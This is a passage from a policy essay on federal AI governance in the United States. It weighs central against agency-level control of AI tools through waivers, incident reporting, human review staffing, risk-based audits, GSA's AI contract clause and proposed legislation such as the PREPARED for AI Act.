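An agency may need to waive a safeguard quickly after a disaster, when waiting for central approval could do more harm than the missing safeguard. The case for central review is stronger when the agency wants to renew the waiver a year later, because by then it has had time to comply.

Reviewing waivers alone would achieve little, though, because agencies rely far more on exclusions. A central reviewer who spent two days on each of the 46 exclusions in DHS's January inventory would need more than four months for that department alone. Reviewing a random sample would take less time and might still deter careless exclusions.

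Incident reporting suits a common rule because one agency's problem may be an early warning to others. The rule is harder to write for AI than for cybersecurity because it needs thresholds to separate ordinary errors, such as one wrongly denied application, from incidents, such as a sudden doubling of wrong denials. Even in cybersecurity, agencies often fail to record what caused an incident.

Schoemaker proposes using contracts to make suppliers report AI incidents and to encourage agencies to share the reports. Sharing matters as much as reporting because if four agencies each receive a complaint about the same update and don't share reports, each may take it for a local fault.

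#### Appeals and human review

Agencies already have different appeal procedures for benefits, travel screening and employment, and M-25-21 sensibly lets them extend those procedures to AI. A common minimum standard could still require agencies to tell people when AI contributed to a decision against them. An agency that screens travellers might need exceptions for security reasons, but it should have to explain them.

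Human review also depends on having enough staff. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports this problem at the Department of Agriculture, where an IT official used the word "untenable". In the fraud example, a clerk who spends half an hour on each flag would need 45 minutes per fraud caught at the loan agency and more than three hours at the pension agency. If the pension agency doesn't have those hours, its clerks may start to approve flags without reading the files. A rule that requires human review should therefore also make the agency show that it has enough reviewers, or limit the tool to the number of flags they can check.

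#### Audits

Common audit questions would make agencies easier to compare, but only if auditors also use the same threshold for their ratings. In cybersecurity, inspectors general have given opposite ratings to agencies with identical scores.

Auditing everything would be expensive. Schoemaker writes that after the 2019 audit of contractors, Defense set up three levels of assurance: a self-assessment, a review of the supplier's security plan with an interview, and an on-site inspection. It then proposed a certification program that would have required most suppliers to pass an outside audit before they could win a contract. Suppliers and agencies objected to the burden, and Defense cut the number of planned audits from 221,286 to 78,085. A draft rule estimated that a company would spend about $14,300 a year on a self-assessment, or $37,000 on an outside assessment and certification. If those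 averages applied to all the suppliers that no longer needed an audit, the change saved them roughly $3 billion a year.

Schoemaker concludes that the government should audit AI systems according to their risk. But if an agency classified a dangerous tool as harmless, the tool would get neither the safeguards nor an audit, so auditors would also need to check a random sample of the tools that agencies consider harmless.

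### Five ways to combine central and local control

A government could choose among at least five broad designs, or combine them.

| Design | Main cost | How an agency could game it | Effect of a bad rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full uniformity | Blocks some useful tools and approves some harmful ones | Tune tools to the required measure | Every agency makes the same mistake |
| Common floor with documented deviations | Staff must write and check reasons | Reuse one vague reason | Agencies can openly depart from it |
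| Shared overlays for similar uses | Somebody must write and update them | Describe a use so that a lighter overlay applies | The mistake spreads among similar uses |
| Central review of waivers | Delay, and a need for expert reviewers | Classify the tool as not high-impact | Reviewers can allow exceptions |
| Requirements scaled to agency capacity | Less protection for people who deal with weak agencies | Plead a shortage of staff | The mistake affects agencies of one size |

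A fully uniform rule is the easiest to audit and probably the easiest to game. If OMB required half of all flags to be right, the pension agency could comply by adjusting its tool to flag only the most obvious frauds. If the tool then caught 30 of the 100 frauds and wrongly flagged 20 honest applicants, 60% of its flags would be right, but it would miss 70 frauds instead of 10. This trade-off might be a good one if a flag stopped payments, but the agency would have made it to satisfy the rule.

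A common floor with documented deviations handles the difference between the two agencies better. OMB could require both agencies to validate the tool on their own cases, and let the pension agency use fewer than 100 fraud cases if it explained why. But this depends on somebody reading the explanations, and DHS left most of this year's downgrades unexplained. The floor also has to be high enough to prevent the errors that matter, as in the model of two agencies with different needs.

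Overlays could save agencies from repeating the same work. An overlay for fraud detection might define what counts as a wrong flag, set the minimum number of test cases and require a human investigation before an agency stops a payment, but let each agency set its own pass mark. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy similarly recommends standard playbooks for AI use cases. Overlays are less useful for a tool that only one agency runs, and choosing the right overlay can be as contentious as deciding whether a use is high-impact.

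An agency's size is a poor guide to the harm it can do, as the example of the Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency shows. Small agencies struggle with the paperwork, but the government would do better to give them more help, for example by lending them a testing team, than to relax their requirements. It should also let them start using high-impact tools only when they can manage them. Lighter requirements could then apply to low-risk tools at agencies of every size.

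All these designs are safer if the government tests a rule before imposing it widely and sets a date to review it. But frequent revision also burdens agencies, as it did when OMB replaced its 2024 safeguards four months after agencies had to comply with them.

### Common rules through contracts

GSA has written more detailed common terms for suppliers than OMB has. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), applied to every contract for AI capabilities. The final clause covers only large language models (the technology behind chatbots) and products in which they are an important feature, if those products handle government data. It would not cover a fraud-detection tool based on an older statistical method.

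Under GSA's AI contract clause, a supplier has seven days to tell the government about a change that materially worsens a model's bias, safeguards or performance (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The government may run its own automated tests and suspend use of the model at any time. Suppliers must also report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours, and the clause overrides conflicting terms of service (Wiley, 2026, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*).

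These terms give agencies information and power that most would struggle to negotiate alone. But the supplier has to recognize that a change is material. A rise in wrong flags from 5% to 6% might look trivial, but it would mean 99 more wrongly flagged applicants for every 10,000 pension applications. The violation reports go to the contracting officer, who may have no reason to know that other agencies use the same model.

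Suppliers including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to earlier versions of the clause, worried about requirements for "unbiased AI principles" and the possible exclusion of open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). GSA removed most references to those principles and relaxed some requirements for fully open models, but not for models released with only their weights, the numerical settings a model learns in training.

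Two rounds of public comment corrected some problems before the rule took effect. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that reactions to the final version were still mixed. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called it a significant improvement, while the Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, thought parts of it could still discourage companies from selling to the government. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to the government's right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content", which could mean different things to different people. Because officials could apply the same contract wording differently, a vague central rule can produce the inconsistency it was supposed to prevent. It can also give officials a pretext for favouring suppliers whose politics they like.

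GSA's clause also does not cover the whole government. In Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026), experts urge the council that writes the government's main purchasing regulation to set common standards. No government-wide regulation governs how agencies may use AI to evaluate bids. Bid evaluation is a good candidate for a common rule because companies bid to many agencies and need to know how each will treat them.

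### Proposals for new laws and the case for discretion

Schoemaker wanted more risk categories than the two OMB used in 2024, arguing that a sorting arm on an assembly line and a missile's guidance system should not face the same requirements. OMB's AI rules exclude national security systems, so the missile is a poor example, but a surgical robot would make the same point. OMB has since reduced the two categories to one. Schoemaker also proposed training for purchasing staff, a central office of AI experts, and outside auditors to assess suppliers, with the government keeping the final decision.

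Senators Gary Peters and Thom Tillis tried to put similar ideas into law with the *PREPARED for AI Act* (*S. 4495*, 2024). The bill would have required agencies to classify AI by risk, evaluate it and monitor it, and would have banned some uses, including emotion detection. In a statement published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, Alexandra Reeve Givens, who leads the Center for Democracy & Technology, praised the bill for writing safeguards into law. The committee approved it, but it died when that Congress ended.

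Such a law would have made it harder for a later administration to drop the safeguards, but also harder to correct mistakes in them. Congress could reduce that risk by putting the duties to test, disclose and offer appeals into law while leaving technical details to OMB or NIST.

A newer bipartisan bill would create a board to review cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, November 2026). Lawmakers also proposed safeguards for federal AI agents. The board could find causes that no single agency can see, but it would probably investigate only major failures, so it might never review a tool that wrongly delays a few hundred pensions.

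A shared test of a widely used model could speed up AI adoption by sparing each agency from repeating it. Supporters of agency discretion argue that central rules have already slowed the government too much. When the White House (2025) announced M-25-21, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed a widening gap in AI adoption largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". Delay does harm people, such as applicants who wait months for a benefit that a good tool could help approve in days. But this is more an argument against slow approvals and duplicated work than against common rules.

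Others want agencies to manage AI through their existing processes. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy interviewed federal technology officials off the record, and all of them wanted to supplement existing frameworks rather than replace them. A few favoured structures built specially for AI, but most feared that separate processes would leave gaps between them. That concern is reasonable when the same tool needs both a security authorization and an AI impact assessment. Existing processes help only if agencies follow them, however, and the Department of Agriculture started most of its AI uses without the security authorization its own rules required.
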